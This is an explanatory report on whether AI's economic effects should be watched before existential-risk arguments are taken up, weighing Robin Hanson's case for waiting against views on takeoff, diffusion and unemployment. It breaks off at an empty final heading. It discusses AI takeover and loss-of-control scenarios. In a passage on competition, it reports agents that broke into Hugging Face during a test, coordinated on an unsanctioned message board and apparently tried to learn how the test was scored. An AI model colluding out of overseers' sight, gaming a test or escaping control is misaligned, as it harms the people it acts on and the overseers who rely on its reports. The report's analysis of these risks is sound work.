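# Should AI's Economic Effects Be Watched Before Existential-Risk Arguments Are Taken Up?

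## The claim and three things it can mean

Some researchers warn that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause human extinction. Economists, AI researchers and policy writers disagree about how this risk relates to AI's economic effects. One position is that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would first change jobs, output and prices, so there is no need to take up arguments about catastrophe until those changes appear.

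The catastrophe in question is usually an existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers most often discuss loss of control as the route to it, where AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Either can occur without the other. A company could lose control of a system that then does only local damage, and people in full control of an AI could use it to design a weapon that kills everyone. Loss of control can also be slow. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the AI policy writer Jess Whittlestone draws on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and others, to describe how this could happen. People hand over one crucial part of society after another to AI until they have little power left over the resources they need to live. In that version, mass job loss is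 already part of the catastrophe, so it is awkward to put one before the other.

In this report, sequencing means taking up economic evidence or economic harms first and catastrophic risk later. People recommend it for forming beliefs, making policy and arguing in public, often in the same sentence, but a good reason for sequencing for one of these purposes can be a poor reason for another.

### Belief, policy and public argument

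The belief thesis is that economic evidence should settle how credible the catastrophic claims are. Freddie deBoer, an essayist and AI sceptic, relied on a similar idea in early 2026 when he offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander that the economy would stay basically "normal" through February 2029. The economist Arnold Kling quotes the offer in *AI and the Economy*. DeBoer chose unemployment, GDP, wages and inequality as his yardsticks because agencies already measure them, whereas people can keep changing what would count as "the Singularity". If AI really were about to revolutionise everything, he reasons, we should see widespread job losses, soaring productivity, collapsing wages in knowledge work or something else on that scale. One of his conditions is that no occupational category in the US labour statistics loses half its jobs. Another uses an unemployment threshold of 18%, which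 some readers thought so high that he could hardly lose on it. DeBoer answered that the rate had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had struggled to find thresholds that the economy would not cross in some unrelated disaster.

The passage that Kling quotes is about whether AI is revolutionary. It supports the belief thesis only with the added premise that an AI dangerous to humanity would have to revolutionise the economy first. The choice of date is a further difficulty, as Kling's own reaction shows. He gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years, but is "not at all persuaded by skepticism" because he expects many or all of the benchmarks to fall within six or eight years. A normal economy in 2029 would win deBoer the bet and leave Kling's view of the early 2030s largely intact.

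Few people would dispute a milder version of the belief thesis, that economic data are some evidence of how far AI has come. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took roughly this position in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, when he asked for more work tracking the automation of American jobs as a possible proxy for AI progress. Such a proxy can move a forecast up or down. The full thesis is much stronger, since it makes the economic record the test of whether the warnings deserve a hearing at all.

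The policy thesis says that governments should deal with economic harms first and hold back on catastrophic risk. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, the Washington research institute, takes a similar position. It recommends that policymakers and AI researchers give the bulk of their time and energy to more urgent AI risks, and it welcomes the turn away from existential risk at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. Those urgent risks extend beyond jobs and wages, so anyone who wants to put economic harms first needs a further argument. "Hold back" can also mean different things. The commentary supports continued research on misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing something other than what their developers intended, and accepts that developers and governments must eventually face the existential risk. A government could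 follow that advice and still pay for a fair amount of safety research, or it could treat "not yet" as a reason to do nothing.

Brookings ranks the issues this way because resources are scarce and AI with general intelligence seems remote. Economic evidence has much bearing only on the second reason. A minister could accept the point about scarcity and still think that unemployment figures are no evidence about extinction.

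The public-argument thesis is that advocates should talk about jobs first. It concerns audiences, so a speaker can follow it while believing that extinction matters far more than employment. Whittlestone recalls a US Senate hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, his own warning that superhuman intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have had in mind "the effect on jobs", but Altman had meant extinction. The exchange can be taken as a reason to start with jobs, since the senator thought of them unprompted, or equally as a warning against doing so, since a listener who mistakes talk of extinction for talk of unemployment may never consider extinction at all.

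Suppose a campaigner thinks a laboratory could build an uncontrollable system while unemployment is still 4%. She rejects the belief thesis, because low unemployment would not reassure her, and the policy thesis, because she wants inspectors in the laboratories this year. At a public meeting she still opens by talking about call centres, because half the people in the hall know somebody who works in one. An economist in the audience might refuse to take extinction seriously until the productivity figures jump, but favour some cheap preparation now because laws take years to write. He might also think it a little dishonest for her to lead with jobs when her main worry is something else. A minister might think job statistics are not evidence about extinction either way, and still put unemployment first because she has time for only one bill this session and knows how to draft one on redundancy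 pay.

All three positions are coherent, so an argument against one may not apply to the others at all. Evidence might show that danger could arrive before economic disruption, meaning large, measurable change that AI causes in employment, wages, output, productivity or prices. Such evidence would badly damage the economist's view. It would also matter to the minister, though she could reply that she still does not know what to put in the other bill. The campaigner could accept it and keep her opening lines.

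### Transformative AI, takeoff and diffusion

Much of the dispute is about whether to watch AI's economic effects first, and the answer depends on how quickly AI systems improve and how quickly the economy adopts them.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so by definition it cannot arrive without economic disruption. Anyone who uses "transformative" and "dangerous" interchangeably therefore makes the belief thesis true by wording alone. Whether a system could become dangerous before it transformed the economy is a factual question that the definition doesn't help answer.

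Takeoff is the period, slow or fast, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Brookings traces one mechanism for a fast takeoff to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) describes the most abrupt scenario, which he calls "foom" and attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, computers remain familiar, weak and slowly improving until a single system suddenly appears that can overwhelm every other power on Earth. Statistical agencies would have nothing unusual to publish the month before such an event, whereas a twenty-year takeoff would give them eighty quarters of data.

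Diffusion is the spread of a technology from invention into products, firms and habits of work, whereas takeoff concerns what the systems can do. Electricity is the standard example of how long diffusion can take. It now touches almost every part of the economy, but, as Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* recounts, its full impact took decades because businesses first had to redesign their warehouses, processes and workflows. Employment and output figures reflect AI's abilities only after workplaces have put them to use. If those abilities grow fast and diffusion is slow, the figures could look ordinary for some time despite large advances in the systems.

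### Why the question is live in December 2026

AI's measured abilities are now far ahead of its measured economic effects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended the test to much longer tasks. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The models do less well on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*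 (2026). The American economy, meanwhile, has changed rather little outside the data-centre boom. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, judge the effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed, and those on aggregate productivity small so far. Someone who holds the belief thesis can find that contrast reassuring, while a critic can take it as a sign that economic data are slow to reflect what AI can do. One of the grounds for waiting has also weakened. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. By November 2026 METR was estimating that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessing that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration,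 as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

### The parties

Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work down. Hanson singles out Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), for expecting AI to advance in unusually large jumps. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, treats unemployment and extinction as basically the same issue, though she grants that either could happen without the other.

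Economists disagree. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in late 2024 that AI would be able to take over or heavily assist with only about 5% of jobs over the following decade. Bryan Caplan expects AI, like electricity or the internet, to take decades to have its full effect. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he describes a bet, running to the end of 2044, with the co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who suspects that AI will change the global economy dramatically but is undecided whether for good or ill. Tyler Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI risk to turn their fears into forecasts an investor could use, and the commentator Matthew Yglesias responds in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). In July 2026, hundreds of other economists, along with computer scientists and some technology executives, signed an open letter saying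 that institutions "must act now" on what AI could do to the economy and employment, as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

Policymakers' attention to AI safety has mostly shifted from one international conference to the next. They gave it a prominent place in 2023 and 2024 and a much smaller one in Paris the year after. Hanson, who has been debating AI risk longer than almost any of them, began arguing with Yudkowsky more than a decade before the 2019 interview. He has held throughout that most of the effort on AI risk should come later, when people can see concrete systems and problems.

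## Robin Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson accepts that AI will one day be a large part of the world and deserve a great deal of attention. But he told AI Impacts that people should usually wait until a thing appears "in a substantial form" before working on its problems, and that anyone who wants to begin sooner has to show that the case is an exception. He still thought some early work was needed, since somebody has to keep asking whether the time has come. He thought a hundred people would probably be enough for that, and perhaps even ten. He was more bothered that AI risk took up so much of the attention of those who think seriously about the future at all.

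The 2019 interview and the 2022 essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* together give the fullest version of his case. It comes down to six premises:

1. Progress across a broad area of technology comes mostly in small steps.
2. AI will displace people one task at a time.
3. Problems with AI will show while they are still small enough to deal with.
4. People need concrete systems to work on before they can learn much about controlling them.
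5. Resources saved now will pay for more analysis later.
6. Early alarm makes later alarm harder to believe.

### Small steps and sudden takeoff

Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean how far progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small ones. He offers several pieces of evidence that most progress isn't very lumpy. The most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is much the same in every academic field. The performance of the best locomotives has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. Hanson also recalled an analysis in which AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at the board game Go, was on trend given the computing power behind it, although it had looked like a jump.

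The 2022 essay also argues that progress is smoother in broader categories. One invention can suddenly transform a narrow field, but energy and transport each contain so many narrow fields that their jumps average out. "Mental tasks" is an even broader category, so an insight that put one system far ahead of all others across all mental tasks would have to be larger than any breakthrough in energy or transport.

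Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff requires such an insight, and the two men argued about it at length in 2008. Hanson traces the disagreement to their different ideas of intelligence. If intelligence has a simple core, finding it would be a huge step. Hanson thinks a mind is more like a large toolbox, with most of its value in the specialised tools, so there is no single discovery of that size left to make.

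Human evolution is a difficult case for Hanson's argument. On his account, human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by modest improvements in abilities such as imitation and voice control. Together these passed a threshold, culture began to accumulate, and one species took over the planet. Small improvements in the parts can therefore greatly change what the whole can do. In 2023 he granted that a single innovation probably lay behind each of the human, farming and industrial revolutions. But he argued that large parts of the existing world grew together each time, and that no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. In the human revolution, however, the other apes did not share in the growth.

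Smooth progress can also be very fast. At the doubling rate that METR reports for the length of task AI can complete, systems would go from completing week-long tasks to completing year-long ones in about twenty months, without a jump. METR has also found that language models can go from almost always failing at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. If that were true across the economy, workers could be caught off guard, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026). Hanson would hardly call a change over a few years a jump, but that is a short time to pass a law or retrain an accountant.

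### How likely is a surprise next year?

Lumpiness determines what an average arrival date implies about the near future. If human-level AI is 200 years off on average and will arrive in one jump that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving in any given year, including the next, is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Hanson calls that yearly chance "pretty high" and accepts that early work makes sense in such a world. The chance is about 5% over ten years and about 9.5% over twenty.

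If the average stays at 200 years but progress comes in many small steps, delays and lucky breaks mostly cancel out. In Hanson's illustration, the work takes perhaps 10% more or less time than expected, so AI arrives between year 180 and year 220. The chance that it arrives within the next twenty years is practically zero.

This second calculation also assumes that people know roughly how far they have to go. Someone could be sure that progress is smooth and 90% sure that human-level AI is 200 years away, but give a 10% chance to its being only 15 years away. For her, the chance of its arriving within twenty years is about 10%, slightly higher than in the one-jump case, so uncertainty about the distance can raise the near-term chance as much as lumpy progress does. Hanson recognized that if people had no idea how close they were, the moment of arrival would again be more or less random. He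 replied that experienced researchers could tell they were nowhere near.

That answer relied on thin data. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015), Hanson said he had asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. He admitted that his small, informal survey might be misleading. Extrapolating from it also means assuming that the next twenty years will resemble the last twenty, which is a lot to assume about a field whose methods keep changing. He preferred this method to asking researchers for dates because their dates were inconsistent. Those who expected computers to do almost everything within 40 or 50 years expected it to take about twice that long for most people to lose their jobs.

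### Jobs as a gauge of progress

If AI displaces people task by task, records of work should show it. Hanson's 2022 essay describes a future in which many suppliers compete and their AI systems are about as specialised as human workers and improve no faster than customers can make use of them. In 2015 he had asked for a historical data series on how quickly automation displaced jobs, and wrote that an unusually high and rising rate "would be an omen worth noticing".

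Late in the 2019 interview, he explained how to build something similar from O*NET, an American database in which people rate about 800 kinds of job on many measures, including a five-point scale of automation. A departure from the trend would suggest that something new was happening in actual businesses. He said the series would track AI's real effects, not "extreme tail possibilities", and would help in deciding when to prepare people for upheaval in the labour market. For early work on AI risk, he proposed a different gauge, a list of hard problems in AI with expert judgements of how close each is to being solved. When the experts judged that they were close, it would be time to build up a research field. Hanson therefore did not make employment the sole test of whether to worry about catastrophe, though people who borrow his argument sometimes do.

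Hanson and Keller Scholl analysed the O*NET ratings in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), using 1,505 expert reports on automation in 832 American job types between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two published scores of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation in the ratings. A set of 25 mundane job features explained about 55%, and the strongest of them was whether equipment sets the pace of the work. The best predictors stayed the same for twenty years. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, gain or lose either pay or workers. *Economics Letters* published a shorter version in 2020, as Hanson reported in *No Recent Automation Revolution*.

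This is decent evidence that no automation revolution was under way in America by 2019. Scholl and Hanson also concluded that workers "have little to fear if such a revolution does come". To reach this bolder conclusion, they had to extrapolate from two decades in which, by their own findings, no such revolution occurred.

Hanson acknowledged in *Automation*, the post that announced the study, that the ratings have a weakness too, because experts may have changed their standards over time. If a job had to be more automated in 2019 than in 1999 to earn the same score, automation could have risen a lot while the average score stayed flat. The job features had also changed in ways that favour automation, enough to raise it by about a third of a standard deviation.

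Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, looked at a narrower group of workers and found something different. They studied what happened after rises in the minimum wage, which give employers more reason to replace low-paid staff with machines. Automation of low-wage work had accelerated since the financial crisis and spread to more kinds of jobs. Employment fell in routine work, both mental and manual, although they also linked automation to higher demand for jobs that involve dealing with people. The two studies are compatible, since Hanson allowed that an average over all jobs could hide effects in narrow categories. Anyone who wants an early warning would therefore do well to watch those categories.

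This gauge also may not measure AI at all. Hanson himself said that most automation has nothing to do with AI research, and a model whose best predictor is the pace of machinery may be poor at detecting software that drafts contracts. In May 2025 he added a note to *No Recent Automation Revolution* saying that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had changed the results little.

### Coups, competition and insurance

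Hanson's third premise is that AI failures will mostly resemble ordinary ones, such as car crashes. Crashes are frequent and each is small, so people could wait for real ones before working out how to prevent them. Similarly, if a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it.

The harder case is an AI that runs a whole firm and stops answering to its investors, or one that runs an army and stops answering to the government. Hanson concedes in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that such an AI might do substantial damage before its owners could cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals already escape control in this way, and he thinks the existing defences against them are usually good enough. He also thinks outsiders have little to fear from a coup in someone else's firm or army, because rival armies limit what a rogue army can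 do, workers can leave a bad employer, and people would have their own AI advisers. Where a failure could hurt bystanders, as with cars and planes, he would rely on legal liability and insurance to cover their losses.

Insurance is the weaker of these two protections. An insurer can pay for a wrecked car or perhaps a wrecked town, but after an extinction nobody is left to pay. Even damage well short of extinction could exceed everything the developer and its insurer own. Liability would then give the developer no reason to guard against the part of the loss it could not pay.

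Competition is a more serious answer, but it works only if AIs can't cooperate more easily with one another than with people. Yudkowsky expects advanced systems to join forces, which Hanson finds quite implausible. An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence for both views. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. As Hanson would predict, the problem appeared in a form that people could survive and study. But hundreds of agents had also cooperated without anyone's approval. All of them belonged to one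 company, so the episode is weaker evidence about what rival companies' systems would do.

A related dispute concerns the agency problem, in which someone hired to act for you serves his own interests instead. Many people assume that a very intelligent AI would make this much worse. Hanson replied in 2019 that the economics literature doesn't find the problem to be worse with smarter agents. That is a fair point against anyone who cites the literature in support of the assumption, but the literature's evidence comes from agents within the human range of intelligence. In *AI risk, again* (2023), Hanson guessed that people could tolerate AI managers who took two or even four times as much for themselves as human leaders do now. He did not derive those multiples from data, and in the scenario he describes, the managers still leave most of the proceeds to their owners.

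Hanson has granted that worse outcomes are possible. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, April 2023), he described a "grabby" revolution in which a coalition of AIs seizes assets and most humans are killed or starve. He noted that human coalitions could attempt the same thing, but that the threat of punishment and the fear of becoming the next victims mostly stop them. That fear would restrain AIs only as long as they expected to need the same protection.

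### Concrete systems and saved money

Hanson argues that early work is futile by asking us to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to prevent nuclear war or police invasions of privacy. They would not have known where to begin. Engineers plan for failures that never happen, but they work from a design. The designer of a nuclear plant can ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke.

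Hanson's interviewers suggested that future AI might look much like the AI of 2019, in which case people could start working on its safety at once. They mentioned Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was developing a way to combine AIs to check one slightly smarter than themselves. Hanson had no objection to that strategy if broad human-level AI might come from existing techniques within twenty years, but he thought this unlikely. His concession matters more now, because developers have agents they can test and have seen some of them misbehave. The need for concrete systems is therefore no longer much of a reason to put off work on systems of that kind, though it still counts against detailed plans for machines that nobody can yet describe.

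The argument for saving also depends on how much time is left. At an illustrative return of 5% a year, a million dollars grows to about 130 million in a century but to less than 1.3 million in five years. A fund of that size might pay for a few more researchers, but only if someone had already trained them. Hanson's own rule was that the time needed to build a field should roughly match the time left before people need it. Under that rule, we should wait if the need is two centuries away, but we may have to hurry if it is ten years away.

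### Crying wolf

Hanson's last premise is that repeated false alarms make people stop listening. He told AI Impacts that enthusiasts have been saying for fifty years that it is time to colonise space, and that people have learned to ignore them. He fears the same will happen with AI risk, and that the public will be so used to false alarms that it waits too long when the danger is real. He would rather have a hundred cautious experts without a hundred thousand excited fans. An engineer loses credibility if she says a pipe will break soon and it holds, but not if she only said it could break.

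Hanson cites computer security as a field that gets this right. Its experts give measured warnings, and nobody accuses them of hype. But he adds that most firms ignore them and carry on with more pressing business. Measured warnings may preserve an expert's credibility without getting anyone to act, so the premise supports careful wording more than silence.

The argument also assumes that the early warnings will look wrong in the meantime. They came to look right to at least one reader, the journalist Dylan Matthews. After attending a conference in 2015, he published an article arguing that AI risk was crowding out other causes. He later withdrew his dismissal in *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, saying that the people he had criticised had turned out to be unusually good at predicting AI's progress. This is only one journalist's change of mind, and predicting AI's abilities well does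 not show that the same people can predict catastrophe.

### What Hanson has revised since 2019

In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. That estimate is best read as a record of how things looked before large language models. He said he would be very surprised to hear anyone with broad experience of AI say "We're almost there". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading laboratory, now says roughly that. According to MIT FutureTech, he thinks AI may be better than nearly everyone at nearly every task soon after 2027. Amodei sells AI, but independent forecasters such as the AI Futures Project also give dates within a few years. These forecasts don't prove that AI able to do every human job is close. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the presenter argues that the year's evidence is less decisive than it first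 appears, and that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

Hanson's position changed less than the field did. In March 2023, when ChatGPT was alarming many people, he still expected the great economic transition to come at some point in the next few centuries. Over roughly a decade, probably because of AI, the world economy would go from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every few months. He thought a decade would give ordinary testing plenty of time to catch systems with the wrong aims. He also argued that chatbots were a strange thing to panic about, because the feared systems would be broadly capable agents that improve themselves and hide their intentions. That argument is weaker now that companies run their models as agents and use them to help build the next ones.

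In 2023 Hanson added a warning that fear could halt AI altogether, as he believes regulation largely halted nuclear power. He also gave more attention to a sudden loss of jobs, which he called "likely enough to be worth considering" in Quillette, although not the most probable outcome. Most people would then lose their ability to earn a living, and without enough charity most might starve. He proposed "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", a policy that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of assets only if AI suddenly takes most jobs. The proposal is consistent with his expectation of gradual displacement, since people insure against events they think unlikely.

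In July 2024 Hanson still put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%. The podcaster Liron Shapira, who debated him that month, put it at around 50%. Hanson told him that he cared most about the share of jobs that AI could do more cheaply than people, and that it would not be at all crazy if humans were still better at some jobs in 2100. In 2019 he had proposed building up the field when experts judged that the hard problems were close to being solved. Many experts now think they are close, but the share of jobs that AI has taken remains small.

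## Whether economic disruption would come before dangerous AI

The case for waiting depends on economic disruption coming before AI becomes dangerous, and early enough for people to do something about it. Here, an AI is dangerous if it could escape human control or help someone kill on a very large scale.

People who expect economic disruption to come before dangerous AI think AI will spread through the economy in stages. A laboratory trains a more capable model, software companies build products on it, workers learn to use them, and firms and laws slowly adapt. Jobs and output shift along the way. In their view, AI could do catastrophic damage only after people have handed it a great deal of work and authority.

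People who expect danger first think a laboratory can skip most of that chain by using each new model in its own research to build a better one. They think the laboratory may soon have a system it can't control, while hospitals and law firms are still deciding whether to buy a version two generations older. The disagreement is largely about whether an AI needs wide adoption to become powerful.

### From invention to adoption

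The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known account of why AI's economic effects should take decades. In slides for a World Bank talk of the same name, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods and abilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as an AI code editor. In early adoption, individuals start using AI, for example to make simple apps. In adaptation, people reorganise what they do around the technology. A review on the law site Jotwell applies the scheme to legal work, where building the next language model is invention, using it to power a better research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

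Each stage has its own causes of delay, and safety is a large one wherever mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier catalogued about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. One newer tool, which the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars improved as better software let them drive on harder roads, which produced data for improving the software further, but this took over two decades because nobody could safely speed it up. Learning about medicines or economic policy may also require experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

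Habits and institutions add to the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after their release. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Adoption figures can also overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

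*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes much of this evidence. It is a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have needed two decades because their software learned inefficiently from data, and future AI could learn more efficiently. The sepsis tool needed a hospital to buy it, install it and train its staff, whereas a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. In one study that the reply cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. This is good evidence that general-purpose AI gets around some of the old barriers, but it doesn't show how much work the doctors were handing over, which is what the figures for work hours measure.

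Even if diffusion takes decades, AI could become dangerous sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But a company that gives a model access to its own servers has deployed it, even if no customer ever uses it. In their 2025 guide, they keep their economic and safety arguments largely separate and say that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. They expect gradual economic change because they think diffusion will be slow. They think catastrophe is avoidable mainly because people can control AI by means such as monitoring and auditing, even if its aims are not quite what its makers wanted. Anyone who cites them for the view that the economy would give the first warning is relying only on their economic arguments.

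### Whether a weaker AI would transform the economy first

Paul Christiano, the safety researcher whom Hanson's interviewers mentioned, argued for a similar order of events on different grounds. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one in which a full four-year doubling of world output ends before the first one-year doubling begins. His main reason for expecting one was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would be worth an enormous amount of money, so people would use it, and the economy would change before its successor arrived.

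"Slow" is a relative term here. World output has been growing at around 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. No statistical agency could miss growth that fast, though confirming a full doubling would take four years.

The definition puts two rates of growth in order but does not specify at which of them an AI first becomes able to escape human control. That could happen in the third year of the four-year doubling, when people would have had plenty of warning, or just before that doubling begins. Christiano's argument also depends on developers selling what they build. If a laboratory kept the slightly worse system for its own research, the system's economic value would be as large as he supposed but would remain mostly unused.

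Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett gave an economic reason to doubt that AI would transform research before the rest of the economy in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. They estimate that R&D spending has accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and that much more came from giving workers more and better equipment. They also argue that researchers do much besides abstract reasoning, such as running equipment and managing projects. An AI that could do all of that could also do much of the work in the rest of the economy, so they expect broad automation to be well under way before AI can replace researchers entirely.

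That argument works well for medicine or chemistry, but less well for AI research, because people do nearly all of it on computers, where today's systems are strongest. Erdil and Barnett can answer that AI research also needs experiments, and that the computing power for them is scarce however many ideas an AI produces. But the size of the market for research doesn't determine what gets automated first. A laboratory might start with its own research to beat its rivals, even if automating call centres would eventually bring in more money.

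Sales do offer some support for the disruption-first view. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he had data for. Growth that fast would soon become visible in the economy. If AI revenue were equal to 0.1% of world output, two more years of eightfold growth would bring it to 6.4%. Customers who pay that much presumably get something for it, and much of that should eventually appear in output or employment. Whether this would happen before dangerous AI arrives depends on what the laboratories can do by then.

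### Lasting unemployment as a late sign

Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy who made the bet with Caplan, thinks people underestimate how capable an AI must be to cause lasting mass unemployment. If AI replaced truck drivers, more than three million Americans would lose their jobs, but most would find others, as workers have done through centuries of automation. To keep them out of work for good, AI would have to outperform them at essentially every task that anyone would pay for. It would need fine motor control and the ability to deal with people face to face, as well as language and logic.

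AI might need fewer abilities to automate science than to make everyone unemployable. Karnofsky uses the term PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement") for AI that can do the work of today's successful scientists and engineers. Such an AI might be very bad at cutting hair or calming a toddler, so everyone could remain employable while it rapidly produced inventions, perhaps including the means of human extinction. Karnofsky thinks there is a solid chance that PASTA would arrive before AI that makes low-skilled workers permanently unemployable. He suspects people tend to expect the reverse because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for machines.

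This is a serious problem for anyone who would wait for unemployment of, say, 18%, but less of one for someone watching output or wages. Karnofsky sets temporary job losses aside, and a PASTA that other companies could buy would raise productivity sharply even if everyone kept a job. Erdil and Barnett's point about equipment also counts against his argument, since a biologist has to do physical work too.

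Economic theory implies that lasting unemployment would come even later than he suggests. A person who is worse than AI at everything can still find work at whatever they are least bad at, as long as AI has more valuable things to do. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht doubts that this protection would last, because AI agents keep getting cheaper and wages can fall only so far. Pay would therefore probably fall before employment did.

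Leicht expects automation to come in two phases. At first AI takes over particular tasks, and the economy adjusts as it did to earlier machines: cheaper services attract more customers, and displaced workers move to jobs that AI can't do. The second phase begins when agents can run whole operations without people in most fields, which leaves few places for workers to move to. He guesses that about five years will separate the phases. During those years, new jobs and steady employment will make people who warned of a deeper upheaval look wrong, even if they are right. Leicht is writing about work rather than extinction, and he doesn't expect AI's abilities to grow explosively enough to merge the two phases. But he shows how someone who expects upheaval can also predict several calm years first, so those years would be weak evidence against upheaval.

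### Losing influence before output changes

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, made a more general objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that people trying to prevent a catastrophe should focus on the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to affect the outcome. World output could still be growing at its usual rate when that happens. By then, an AI might be extremely good at persuasion, hacking or military planning, or a small group might have used one to gain a lead nobody else could close.

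Power can change hands without much change in how much people produce and sell. When Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, the conquest decided the future of millions of people but would have made little difference to an estimate of world output that year. Kokotajlo has written about such conquests as precedents for a takeover by AI. They don't establish that an AI takeover would also leave output largely unchanged. The Spaniards also arrived with ships, steel and allies, while a model on a server would have to acquire whatever it needed instead.

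Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) draws on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm both informs people of a fire and lets everyone know that they can leave without looking foolish. He expects no equivalent for human-level AI, and thinks that many experts will go on calling it distant until it is very near. Even the people building it may misjudge how near it is, as Wilbur Wright did in 1901 when he told his brother that man would not fly for fifty years. They flew two years later.

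Yudkowsky's essay doesn't rule out economic data as the alarm. They might seem well suited to the role, since a neutral agency publishes them on a fixed day each month and many people hear about them on the news. Ruling them out would take the further argument, from Karnofsky or Kokotajlo, that the figures may move too late. Events have also weakened Yudkowsky's forecast a little. Hundreds of economists signed the open letter of July 2026 without waiting for an alarm, while AI's measured effects on the economy were still small.

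### Laboratories as first adopters

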